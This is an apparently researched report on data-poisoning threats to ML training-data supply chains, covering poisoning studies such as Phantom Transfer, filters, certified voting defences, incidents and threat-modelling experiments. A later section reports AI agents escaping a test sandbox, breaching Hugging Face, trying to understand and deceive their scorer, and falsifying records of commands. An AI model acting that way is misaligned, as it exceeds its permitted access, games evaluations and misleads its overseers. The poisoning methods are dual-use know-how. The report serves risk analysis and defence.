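In 2021 ETSI reasoned that poisoned items must lie outside the range of expected inputs, because otherwise their effect would be limited. Both filters rely on a similar assumption, that the poison must look unusual or do visible damage.

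### Stronger filters in 2026

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, produced poisoned data that violates this assumption. They told one language model, the teacher, to favour a target such as the United Kingdom while giving short answers to everyday prompts from a public set of 52,000. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns, such as "Parliament", or in which another model detected even slight approval of the target. The remaining answers were bland, such as one that explained an API as "A software intermediary."

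Models trained on these answers still picked up the preference. This is a form of subliminal learning, but it uses ordinary text instead of lists of numbers and works between models from different developers. When Google's Gemma 3 wrote the text and the target was Ronald Reagan, the attack succeeded in 96% of tests on a Qwen model and in 74% on Llama 3.1, where number lists had had no effect. It succeeded in only 6% of tests on a newer Gemma model. None of these models showed the preference after training on clean answers.

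The researchers then tried to remove the poison with 11 defences, though one appears to be a control that deletes 10% of the answers at random. They compared word frequencies with those of clean data and used four statistical methods that look for unusual items. They also gave a judging model a full description of the attack and told it to delete suspicious answers, and had another model rewrite every answer. Finally, they trained a classifier on labelled examples of the poison, but it was right only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among its five categories.

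None of these defences consistently stopped the attack, although the judge did find and remove answers with plausible traces. For example, it removed a list of party supplies that included "bin liners", presumably because the phrase is British.

The same kinds of judge and word-frequency check did, however, stop more conventional poisoning. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports mixed results for a filter called CUBE, which can work well when the trigger is a change of writing style. After adding a filter, an analyst could reasonably lower the likelihood score for conventional poisoning but leave the score for a dishonest supplier of model-generated text unchanged. The analysis therefore needs separate entries for the two attacks.

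The attacker in *Phantom Transfer* also needs much more control than the fireworks dealer. Unless otherwise noted, the poisoned teacher wrote every answer in the dataset. When the researchers mixed in clean answers, the attack's success depended on the poisoned share of the data, whereas Souly and colleagues found that backdoors depend on a fixed number of poisoned samples. In *Phantom Transfer*, 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The realistic threat is therefore a vendor who supplies most of a fine-tuning set. The main tests measured which things a model calls its favourite, which is far from harmful behaviour, although the researchers could also make the preference appear only after a password.

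Questioning the trained models sometimes revealed the attack, but less often when the attack depended on a password. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining such audits with provenance records and checks on the dataset as a whole.

### A majority vote with a guarantee

Another approach is to accept that some poison will get in and limit its effect. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents an early method of this kind with a mathematical guarantee. A program assigns each labelled picture to one of *k* groups using a hash of the picture, so that adding other pictures can't move it to a different group. Engineers train a separate model on each group. Every model then classifies each new picture, and the most common answer becomes the final one.

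Let *n*₁ be the number of votes for the winner and *n*₂ the number for the runner-up. Adding or deleting one training picture changes one group, and so at most one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 2. After *r* changes, the lead is at least

*n*₁ − *n*₂ − 2*r*

The answer can't change as long as this number is positive, which means that *r* must be less than (*n*₁ − *n*₂)/2. (If the lead falls to exactly zero, the result depends on the rule for breaking ties.)

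Suppose the marketplace trains 50 models and uses them to classify a new listing. Fireworks gets 31 votes, toys 12 and candles 7. The lead is 19, so the answer is safe against 9 changes, which would leave the vote at 22 to 21 in the worst case. A tenth change could make it 21 to 22. The guarantee depends on each listing's margin, but with *k* models it cannot exceed *k*/2 changes.

A planted picture counts as one change. Swapping a picture on a lapsed domain counts as two, because it removes the old picture from one group and adds a new one, possibly to a different group. The listing above is therefore safe against nine planted pictures but only four swapped ones. To withstand the dealer's 100 planted pictures, it would need a lead of at least 201 votes, which requires more than 200 models.

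The marketplace can rely on the guarantee without knowing whether its data is already poisoned, because a clean dataset that differs from it by no more than 9 changes would have produced the same answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee can also cover backdoors, provided that the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data. The guarantee rules out harm from reordering too, because Levine and Feizi sort each group before training and fix the program's random choices. But an intruder who controls the training program could skip the sorting.

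The price is accuracy, since each model sees only a small part of the data. These are Levine and Feizi's results for three standard collections of pictures:

| Training pictures | Models | Accuracy | Changes tolerated for half the test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| 50,000 everyday objects and animals | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
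| 50,000 everyday objects and animals | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| 50,000 everyday objects and animals | 1,000 | 44.52% | not reached |
| 39,209 German road signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| 39,209 German road signs | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |

Adding models increases protection for easy images such as digits, with little loss of accuracy. With road signs, however, doubling the number of models makes both accuracy and protection much worse, because models that have learned too little disagree, which shrinks the winning margins.

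If the carmaker doubted only its annotators, it would do better with a variant that assumes nobody has tampered with the photographs. In this variant, every model learns from all the photographs without their labels, but uses only its own group's labels. With 400 models, the road-sign system was 95.80% accurate and tolerated 176 changed labels for half the test photographs.

Later researchers improved the method, for instance by reusing each item in several models (*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, 2022). There may not be much room for improvement. If the unproven conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is right, the original method is already within a constant factor of the best possible protection when it uses the most data-efficient way of learning.

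### Voting with language models

A vote is harder to apply to generated text, because changing one word affects all the words that follow, and many different sentences can be equally acceptable. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, therefore calculate both how many changes an attacker needs to alter the output at all and how many to produce a particular harmful output.

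The two numbers can differ even in the fireworks vote. Ten changes could turn the answer into "toys", but the dealer wants "candles", which has only 7 votes. Twelve changes would tie fireworks and candles at 19 votes each, so the dealer needs a thirteenth to be sure of winning.

In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 small language models on separate parts of a set of 50,000 examples of software-tool use. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different tool. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before this training. Measuring how much accuracy is lost by dividing the data would require a different comparison, with a single model trained on all 50,000 examples.

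Running 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor also increased the time per answer from 0.3 to 150 seconds, though enough parallel hardware would bring it back down. Training only the last three layers of each model made the system about six times faster, but lowered its accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 changes.

Voting can help against far more changes than its guarantee covers. No vote of 20 models can guarantee safety against more than 10 changes. Yet when the researchers poisoned 10% of the data used to teach models which answers people prefer, one attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.73% against a vote of 20. This may be because each model saw only a twentieth of the poisoned examples. If so, voting should help much less against *Phantom Transfer*, which depends on the share of examples that are poisoned, not their number,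 because dividing the data leaves that share about the same in every group. This prediction still needs testing.

All the voters in these experiments started from the same pre-trained model, and the guarantee covers only the data added afterwards. If the original model contained a backdoor, all 500 might vote for the attacker's answer. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors as an open problem.

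### Federated learning

Federated learning never moves the raw data, which removes some opportunities to tamper with the data in transit or in a central store. According to ETSI's 2021 report, federated learning had also made poisoning less effective in some cases, because each attacker has a smaller share of a larger and more varied pool of data. But the supply chain behind each participant's updates is much harder to assess.

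Any of these updates may be harmful, so the way the server combines them matters. Suppose ten carmakers train a shared road-sign model, and for one parameter nine of them propose a change of +1 while a dishonest one proposes −100. The dishonest participant reverses the result if the server takes the average, which is −9.1, but not if it takes the median, which is still +1.

The median works less well against an attacker who stays within the normal range and changes many parameters slightly. It can also suppress honest participants with unusual data. A carmaker whose cameras mostly record snow-covered signs may send updates that look as unusual as an attacker's. ETSI notes that participants' data usually differs. It considers general degradation a manageable risk but regards a malicious participant with poisoned examples as a greater danger than in ordinary training.

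### Retraining on trusted data

The evidence for retraining on trusted data, one of ETSI's five principles, is mixed. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* calls training a compromised model on new data "not universally protective". It also describes a test in which continued training worked quite well but needed more computation and more clean data. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, training on clean data weakened a backdoor only slowly.

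Part of the difficulty is that clean data may contain nothing that contradicts the backdoor. If no trusted road-sign picture has a yellow square on it, training on those pictures is unlikely to change how the model responds to one. Some methods use a small clean set in other ways. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists methods for detecting a poisoned model, recognising poisoned inputs and restoring the model's normal behaviour. All of them require access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model from a supplier may not have.

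Retraining from scratch on trusted data alone removes the poison if the data is clean, but people can check only so many pictures. Levine and Feizi's results give a rough idea of how much accuracy a small training set loses. Each of their 50 road-sign models trained on about 780 pictures, and on average the models were right 74% of the time, compared with 89% for their combined vote. A carmaker that could vouch for only 780 photographs might have to accept a similar loss.

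Retraining often limits the influence of any one poisoned dataset, according to ETSI, but at the price of more openings for attackers.

### Countermeasures as new assets

Many countermeasures are simply policies or changes to the design, as ETSI (2025) notes, but most of those for training data bring in something new to protect when the analyst repeats the TVRA:

| Countermeasure | New asset | Possible attack |
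|---|---|---|
| Signed hash tree | private key | sign the root of an altered dataset |
| Provenance records | record database | attribute a planted picture to a trusted source |
| Outlier removal | trusted reference pictures | move the centre towards the planted pictures |
| RONI | test set | add matching false captions, so that poison looks harmless |
| Judging model | the model and its own training data | plant a behaviour that makes it accept certain items |
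| Majority vote | vote-counting program | change the result without poisoning anything |
| Federated learning | central server | alter the shared model directly |
| Retraining | trusted dataset | get a poisoned item approved as trusted |

Repeating the analysis can reverse an apparent improvement. Suppose the marketplace pays for a commercial model that compares each picture with its caption and rejects mismatches. A crude picture of fireworks captioned as a candle would probably fail this check. The analyst might decide that the dealer now needs an expert (6 points instead of 3) and, under ETSI's rule about attackers who use machine learning, bespoke equipment (7 instead of 0). The attack potential of the planted picture then rises from 8 to 18, and its risk falls from 6 to 4.

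The analyst then lists the judging model as an asset and asks who else can use it. If it is a public service, the dealer can open an account, test pictures of sparklers on it and upload only those that pass. This takes no expertise or special equipment, so the attack potential returns to 8 and the risk to 6. ETSI's advice to limit how many queries a model accepts would not help the marketplace, because the dealer's queries go to the supplier.

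## Incidents and what they reveal

In all those tests, the researchers staged the attacks themselves. There is much less evidence from outside the laboratory. In 2021, ETSI found no published case in which a compromised data supply chain had done substantial real-world harm. It instead listed four cases of poisoning by other routes, reasoning that a supply chain attack could have similar effects.

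### The cases known in 2021

Two of the four incidents were research studies. One showed in 2008 that poisoned training data could make a spam filter unusable. In the other, researchers added false records to a medical dataset used to set doses of an anticoagulant, which considerably changed the dose for more than half of the patients.

The other two cases, which happened in public, came to ETSI from the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a 2020 catalogue by Microsoft, MITRE and others that MITRE later developed into ATLAS. In the better-known case, a chatbot for 18- to 24-year-olds learned from its conversations on social media. Within 24 hours, a coordinated campaign by users had made its messages increasingly offensive, and its operators soon withdrew it. Here the attackers did corrupt the training data, and they didn't need to break in because they were supplying it.

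An analyst using TVRA could have rated this attack accurately. It took no more than a day and needed no expertise, inside knowledge, restricted access or special equipment, so all five factors score 0. That puts the attack in the basic band, with a likelihood of at least 2 whoever the attackers are. But the analyst would first have had to list the attack, and ETSI's suggestion that human users usually belong to the environment would have made them less likely to do so. The case also casts doubt on the SPATIAL researchers' rating of user feedback as only a moderate threat, because a coordinated crowd can affect many labels.

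The second public case involved a website that scans files for malware. After reports of one ransomware family increased, investigators found that somebody had submitted many very similar files, most of them altered so that they could not run. ETSI describes this as an apparent attempt to have the files classified as malicious, but that purpose is inferred, and ETSI doesn't report whether any malware detector learned from the files.

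### Text aimed at models, and text that only ends up there

Since then, much of the public discussion has concerned propaganda. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* mentions a study from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. The study described a coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian disinformation. Follow-up research by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that popular chatbots cite websites associated with the network.

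These citations do not by themselves show that training data was poisoned, because many chatbots search the web while they answer and can cite a page published that morning. Such a page affects the answer without affecting the model. ETSI distinguishes attacks that make a model do the wrong thing from attacks that make it learn the wrong thing, and a citation is direct evidence only of the first kind. The network's aim is also hard to establish from its pages, which could also be meant for human readers or search engines.

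Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues (2026) claim in *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models* that Russian actors have deliberately seeded major datasets with manipulative content. To show that this content changed a model, researchers would have to find it in the model's training set. They would then have to turn off web search and compare the model's answers with those of a similar model that had not trained on it.

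The same article describes data voids, or subjects on which very little information exists, which could also explain some of the citations. If hardly anybody else has written about an obscure rumour, a search will return the propaganda. An attacker can exploit a void on purpose, but a chatbot can also cite propaganda because of a void that nobody set out to exploit. A test could compare answers about obscure subjects with answers about well-covered ones. If the propaganda appeared only in answers about the obscure subjects, a void would be the more likely cause. The cause affects the choice of countermeasure, because filtering the training set does not block pages that the chatbot finds later.

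The motive is much clearer when activists openly encourage people to spoil training data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes plans to flood the web with misleading text and artists' use of Nightshade, a tool that subtly alters pictures to make them harder for models to learn from. Neither is evidence of damage. TechRadar considers commercial chatbots difficult targets because their developers filter the data, and sees a greater risk to hospitals and banks, whose models often rely on narrower datasets with fewer checks.

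A hospital's analyst could easily underrate these activists, because they have no interest in the hospital and their motivation to attack it would be very low on TVRA's scale. But if the hospital collects a spoiled page, it gets the same false material as anyone else who collects it.

False or irrelevant material can also reach the web without anyone intending to corrupt a model. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged what it calls "agent spam". According to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*, its AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using software tools) had posted material on other organisations' sites during training and tests, in ways that may have altered information there. Some agents had used public wiki pages as shared message boards. A program that copied such a wiki before the clean-up would also have collected the messages.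 The account of what happened on the sites comes from OpenAI itself, but it is only a possibility that any of the material entered a training set.

### Break-ins at a dataset hub

Hugging Face hosts models and datasets for download, which makes it part of many data supply chains. In 2024 it detected unauthorised access to Spaces, its service for sharing AI applications, and suspected that the intruder had obtained some users' secrets, such as access tokens. Dataconomy (2024) reported that the company revoked tokens and advised users to switch to ones with narrower rights. No changes to data were reported, but someone with a token that permits writing can replace a dataset under its owner's name.

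Criminals have also used the hub to distribute malware. According to CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026), a repository that posed as OpenAI's delivered a credential-stealing program to 244,000 users. The number of users affected may be lower, since not everyone who receives a malicious program runs it. The program collected items such as login keys and passwords for code repositories, sent them to the attacker and deleted itself.

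This incident also involved theft rather than poisoning, but it could change a rating. The marketplace's analyst gave the stolen password 4 points for time, assuming the fireworks dealer would need up to a month. If the dealer could buy a password that such a program had already collected, a week might be enough. The time score would then fall to 1 and the attack potential from 14 to 11, which is in the enhanced-basic band. This would raise the likelihood from 2 to 3 and the risk from 4 to 6, which is critical.

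The most serious case came in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Some agents reached the internet, found Hugging Face users' credentials already exposed there, and uploaded a dataset built to exploit the program that processes Hugging Face uploads. The program first disclosed confidential information and later ran the agents' commands. OpenAI reports that within 13 hours of running their first commands, the agents had administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face's computers.

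The malicious dataset was meant to give access to the computers, not to train a model. Conventional threat modelling can find this kind of danger, as it did with the malformed image in the Husky AI case study.

### Whether the agents changed any data

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, and made the stronger claim that its own software packages were "verified clean". According to the security company Elastic's summary of a later timeline, the only customer content the agents accessed was solutions to hacking tests, stored in five datasets, and they didn't affect other public material.

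OpenAI's narrative of the intrusion is consistent with this claim of "no tampering", in that it describes no change to the examples in anybody's existing training set. But the agents did add files to the hub. They created datasets of their own, used a public one to pass commands and results, and copied private material into public dataset repositories, in one case as an encrypted archive in five parts.

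The agents may well have been able to alter datasets on Hugging Face. Before the main intrusion, one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access. Anyone with such credentials can alter the owner's datasets without breaking into Hugging Face. An analyst should record the incident as both a data exposure and an opportunity to alter data.

Exposure alone can make test data less useful. If a model has had access to the solutions to a test, its score no longer shows how well it can solve new problems. ETSI's mapping of problems to life-cycle stages would not prompt an analyst to record this loss of confidentiality.

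The agents made one substitution inside OpenAI's own systems that closely resembles the lapsed domain case. They got a software repository to store a package they controlled under a trusted package's name, so later requests for the trusted package could have returned theirs. OpenAI found no evidence that any other program fetched or ran it. The package was part of a hacking test, not training data, but a hash check would expose the swap, as it does for a picture on a lapsed domain.

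### Attackers with no interest in the target

The first explanation for the attack was that the agents were trying to cheat. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. In August, two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research published a different account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked.

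To pass, an agent had to hack a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some tasks were impossible because of faults in the test. The agents soon worked out how to compute the flags without hacking anything, but they believed the scorer would read their records and reject flags obtained this way. OpenAI had apparently not built that check. Hundreds of agents then cooperated to find out how the scorer worked so they could deceive it, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

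*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the same inquiry, lists learning about the scorer as the agents' most common reason for joining. Other reasons were finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining shared credentials or infrastructure. Fortune's explanation therefore had some basis but was incomplete. The investigators inferred these motives from about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Other AI agents, which the investigators describe as often unreliable, did much of the reading. The written reasoning may also not reflect what produced an action.

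TVRA has no obvious motivation rating for such an attacker. Its scale bases motivation on how much value the attacker sees in the system, and these agents saw Hugging Face only as a place to look for clues. ETSI assigns very high motivation to fully automated attacks by default, but that rating suits software that does nothing but attack, such as a computer worm, better than a general-purpose model taking a test.

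The choice makes a large difference. Suppose that Hugging Face's analyst had scored the intrusion in advance, with up to a week of work (1 point), multiple experts (8), restricted knowledge (3), moderate opportunity (4) and, because the attackers use machine learning, bespoke equipment (7). The sum is 23, in the high band. With significant capability and an impact of 3, the motivation rating alone produces these results:

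| Motivation | Threat level | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (curious) | low | 1 | 3, major |
| Medium (interested) or high (committed) | severe | 2 | 6, critical |
| Very high (focused) | critical | 3 | 9, critical |

Distinguishing the threat source from the threat actor doesn't help here. The source is supposed to want the attack and benefit from it, but OpenAI did not want this one. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An analyst who rated OpenAI's motivation instead of the agents' would judge the attack much less likely than it was.

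ETSI's default would have given the most useful warning, although its stated reason doesn't quite apply. OpenAI had trained the main model involved to be highly persistent, and persistence probably predicts an agent's behaviour better than its interest in the target does. An analyst could use the motivation scale to record how long an attacker is likely to keep trying, and could ask whose task might involve going through the system as well as who would want to harm it. But if analysts rated every automated attacker as very highly motivated, the scale would no longer distinguish between them, and one incident is not enough to decide whether they all deserve that rating.

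The agents mostly sought to read Hugging Face's data, but they also falsified records when that served their goals. In about 7% of the records that METR evaluated, an agent ran one command but made it look as if it had run another. According to Greenblatt, the cases the investigators saw were easily noticed trials. If a developer later trained a model on such records, the model would learn from false data that no outsider had supplied.

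### Estimating likelihood from a short list

Counting entries in an incident database can give a misleading estimate of the likelihood of poisoning. One example is the entry for the July intrusion, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026). Its AI-generated summary mentions the dataset-processing pipeline, so a search for attacks on datasets would probably return it. But the monitor classifies the event as an incident because an AI system caused harm, whether or not anyone altered training data, so counting it as a poisoning case would be a mistake.

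A more serious difficulty is that databases contain only the incidents somebody noticed. Hugging Face discovered the July attack, which left more than 17,000 recorded events, within days. Earlier, quieter activity took longer to discover. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, an independent researcher found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. He found this only after OpenAI had published its August report. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the events of 13 May, but researchers told Reuters that the probing went beyond what the report described. They found no evidence that the probing had led to a breach.

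Poisoning can leave even less evidence. The Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026), a legal commentary, notes that weeks or months may pass between the poisoning and the first strange behaviour. The model's answers may shift in ways that are hard to distinguish from ordinary drift, with no log entry for the change. The chatbot was an exception because its new behaviour was offensive and public, whereas a backdoor triggered by a yellow square on a stop sign would not attract such attention.

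Some simple arithmetic shows how little a lack of known cases can prove. Suppose that *N* poisoning attacks have succeeded, and that each has the same independent chance *q* of becoming publicly known. The probability that nobody has heard of any of them is

(1 − *q*)ᴺ

The table gives the largest number of attacks for which this probability is still at least 5%.

| Chance that an attack becomes known | Largest number of attacks |
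|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |
| 0.1% | 2,994 |

If most attacks become known, the absence of known attacks is good evidence that there have been very few. If only one in a hundred becomes known, that absence is compatible with almost 300 attacks. It is also compatible with no attacks in every row of the table, so the difficulty of detecting poisoning can't show that it is common or that it is rare.

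A lack of reported poisoning attacks should at least slightly lower an analyst's estimate of how many have occurred. Suppose the analyst thinks it equally likely that there have been no attacks or 50. If each attack had a 1% chance of becoming known, the absence of reports should lower the probability of 50 attacks from 50% to about 38%. If the chance were 10%, the probability should fall to about 0.5%. The size of the change depends mostly on the chance that an attack becomes known, which nobody has measured for poisoning in general.

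An organisation can estimate part of *q* for its own data. A colleague could plant 20 harmless false items in a test copy of the dataset and count how many the curators find. If they find two, the detection rate is probably between 1% and 32%, a wide range but better than a guess. The chance that the public hears of an attack is even lower, because a company that discovers poisoned data may not disclose it.

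Even a reliable worldwide total of attacks would not show how likely an attack on a particular dataset is. CipherWatch counts 150,000 datasets on Hugging Face. If 298 attacks had each hit a different one, the average risk would have been about 1 in 500, but attackers presumably prefer widely used datasets. The marketplace's analyst would need to know how often attackers choose datasets like the marketplace's.

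TVRA partly avoids this problem because it derives likelihood from the difficulty of an attack and the strength of the attacker rather than from past frequency. The lack of cases can still affect the result if the analyst takes it as a sign that nobody is interested. If the marketplace's analyst lowered the dealer's motivation from medium to very low for this reason, the threat level would fall from moderate to low. The planted picture would stay a critical risk, but the stolen password would become a minor one, even though the analyst had learned nothing new about the cloud store's security.

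## How well analysts find and rate threats

An analyst who has never heard of data poisoning is unlikely to list it in a TVRA, and one who knows it only from the news may base its rating on the reported cases. Surveys give some idea of what practitioners know, but an experiment is needed to show which threats they would find in an analysis.

### What practitioners know and fear

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed a machine-learning developer and someone responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. Only five organisations claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about protection, 22 said they lacked the right tools. One security analyst said attacks on models looked "futuristic" and was more worried about phishing and malware.

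The interviewers also asked each organisation which attack on a list would affect it most. Poisoning came first with ten votes, ahead of model theft with six, and nobody chose "attacking the ML supply chain". Organisations that cared about suppliers could still have voted for another attack, because each had only one vote and poisoned data from a supplier could count as either poisoning or a supply-chain attack. The published votes add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations.

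Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning ranked so high because people remembered Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users taught to be offensive. One financial technology company mentioned Tay by name. If this explanation is right, the votes partly reflected publicity, and a threat without a famous case, such as an image planted before a dataset snapshot is taken, would get less attention than it deserves.

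Many security analysts also assumed that the popular machine-learning toolkits had already been tested against such attacks. An analyst who assumed this during a TVRA could exclude a threat without scoring it. The sample, now six years old, contained no startups and many organisations in security-sensitive fields, so awareness elsewhere may have been even lower.

A later questionnaire, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), described each attack in plain words and added an invented one, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. The invented attack is a sensible control because someone who worries about it as much as about real poisoning may worry about anything that sounds technical.

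In the newest survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) questioned only 12 professionals, some recruited at a conference in 2023. People with a security background were more likely to be concerned about attacks on machine learning, but a background in machine learning had no significant link with concern.

These results are tentative. The probability of so strong a link arising by chance was 0.017 for security education and 0.035 for security work. Because the researchers ran six tests, a common correction requires a value below 0.05 ÷ 6, or about 0.008, and neither result meets it. The corresponding values for machine learning were 0.101 and 0.056, and the second is close to the usual threshold of 0.05. Twelve people are too few to show that the two backgrounds differ in their effect.

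Kakkad and colleagues also summarise two earlier interview studies. Bieringer and others found that practitioners at small companies often confused attacks on models with ordinary security problems. An analyst who confuses the two might well put a password on the photo store and consider the training data protected. Mink and others interviewed 21 people and found that a main obstacle was a lack of exposure to attacks on models and to tools for dealing with them.

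Researchers can read what developers write to each other instead of asking them questions. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) uses discussions on community platforms to study security problems and their solutions. This approach avoids prompting people with a list of attacks, but developers can only post about problems they have noticed, so the discussions miss backdoors that go undetected.

### Who can reach the training data

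Practitioners may describe how their own systems work more reliably than they judge which attacks to fear. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI about who could access their data and models. In the survey, 71.6% said third parties could not access their training data, and 6.6% said the data was public.

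The first figure is only partly reassuring because many of the inaccessible training sets included public data. Among respondents whose training data was inaccessible, 47.1% used no public data. At least 42% used some, and for about 17% it made up more than half of the training set.

A company can restrict access to a finished dataset even if it gathered the data from the open web. If the marketplace's analyst asked a colleague whether outsiders could access the training data, the colleague could therefore truthfully say no. If the analyst then rated the opportunity for every poisoning attack as "none", each attack, including the planted picture, would gain 999 points. It would be better to ask who could change the data before the company collected it.

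Grosse and colleagues also compared these answers with the assumptions in academic research. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers from an earlier review, the attacks altered 10% to 30% of the training data, and in the other three they altered more. The team estimates that fewer than 11% of its respondents took 10% to 30% of their data from public sources. Most took none, less than 10%, or a large share. The team concludes that academic researchers have often overestimated what an attacker can do.

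This criticism was fair for the attacks the critics reviewed, but it doesn't apply to attacks that need only a few hundred documents or 0.01% of an image dataset. The public share of a dataset is also a poor measure of how much one attacker controls.

Nearly half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned models from third parties, so they also depended on data that those parties had chosen.

Knowledge of AI security did not correlate significantly with who could access the data or how much of it was public. People who knew more about AI in general used somewhat less public data, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). The survey can't show whether they avoided public data because they understood the risk or because they worked for companies with plenty of their own data.

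In their questionnaire, Grosse and colleagues asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 100, how detectable an attack would be and how easily they could assess the quality of their training data. The answers clustered around 50, as one would expect from guesses, and the researchers discarded them. Asking a team for a number probably won't tell an analyst how long a poisoned dataset would go unnoticed.

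The survey relied on self-reports, mostly from people at European and North American companies. It could miss routes into the data that the respondents didn't know about, for example through a vendor that collects from the web without saying so.

### Hits and misses in STRIDE exercises

Controlled studies give people a description of a system, ask them to list the threats, and compare their lists with a reference list. Researchers usually report two measures:

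precision = correct threats reported ÷ all threats reported

recall = correct threats reported ÷ all threats on the reference list

Low precision means that the team wastes time on false alarms. Low recall means that it overlooks real dangers, which is usually worse.

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen asked 57 master's students to find threats in a digital publishing system through which journalists submit articles and readers buy newspapers. Over the first two years, 41 students worked in ten teams. These teams averaged 21 correct threats and 5 wrong ones, and overlooked 39. In the third year, four more teams analysed a version with login and access controls and did slightly worse.

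| Study | Students | System | Wrong, as a share of threats reported | Overlooked, as a share of the reference list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | 41 | digital publishing | 19% | 64% |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year | 16 | digital publishing with access controls | 24% | 69% |
| Tuma and Scandariato | 110 | home monitoring | 38% and 42% | differed between variants |
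| Mbaka and Tuma | 45 | home monitoring | 60% and 57% | not measured |

Tuma and Scandariato (2018), in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, tested two variants of STRIDE, one in which analysts examine each element of the diagram separately and one in which they examine pairs of interacting elements. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated the comparison with new students. Neither study found a significant difference in precision. Each pair of percentages in the table gives the element variant first.

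The lower precision in the replication has several possible causes. The students worked mostly in pairs instead of larger teams and had about two hours instead of four. The markers also counted any entry without a description or a stated assumption as wrong. One team listed 70 threats, of which 7 were correct, and the researchers concluded that its members had not understood the task.

Teams also varied widely around these averages. In the publishing study, the most successful team found 53 of the 55 threats on its reference list, while the least successful found 8 of 60. The median team found about a quarter. The most successful team had chosen the smallest part of the system to analyse, with seven elements in its diagram, and may have been more thorough because it had less to cover. But it also reported 15 wrong threats, the most of any team.

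Teams that thought the search for threats was harder found more of them, perhaps because they had realised how much there was to look for. Spending more time didn't reliably lead to finding more. Scandariato and colleagues had the impression that most students didn't know how many threats they were missing, which is a good reason to distrust an analyst's feeling that a list is complete.

These studies can show how well beginners apply a known checklist. For the publishing system, the researchers counted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry in a published catalogue, so the results can't show whether STRIDE leads people to unfamiliar threats. If a student had written that a reporter might file a false story from a genuine account, a threat much like the planted picture, the markers would have counted it as wrong unless the catalogue had a matching entry.

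None of these experiments used a machine-learning data supply chain, so applying a figure such as 64% to one would be risky. The share of overlooked threats could be lower for a small project with a simple diagram, or higher where the threats come from people the diagram leaves out.

### Professionals, and agreement between analysts

Students lack experience, so results from industry are a useful check. In *Finding security threats that matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues compared ordinary STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant in which analysts first consider which assets matter most and then follow attack scenarios through the diagram. According to the preprint on Tuma's website, the study had 15 participants from two automotive organisations, and each organisation had one team per technique.

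Teams found threats at the same rate with both techniques, but the eSTRIDE teams found twice as many high-priority ones. Security expertise had only a small effect. There were only four teams, so the difference in high-priority threats could come from the people rather than the technique. Starting with assets could still plausibly help with training data, because a carmaker that first identifies its most important assets would probably list its labelled photographs early.

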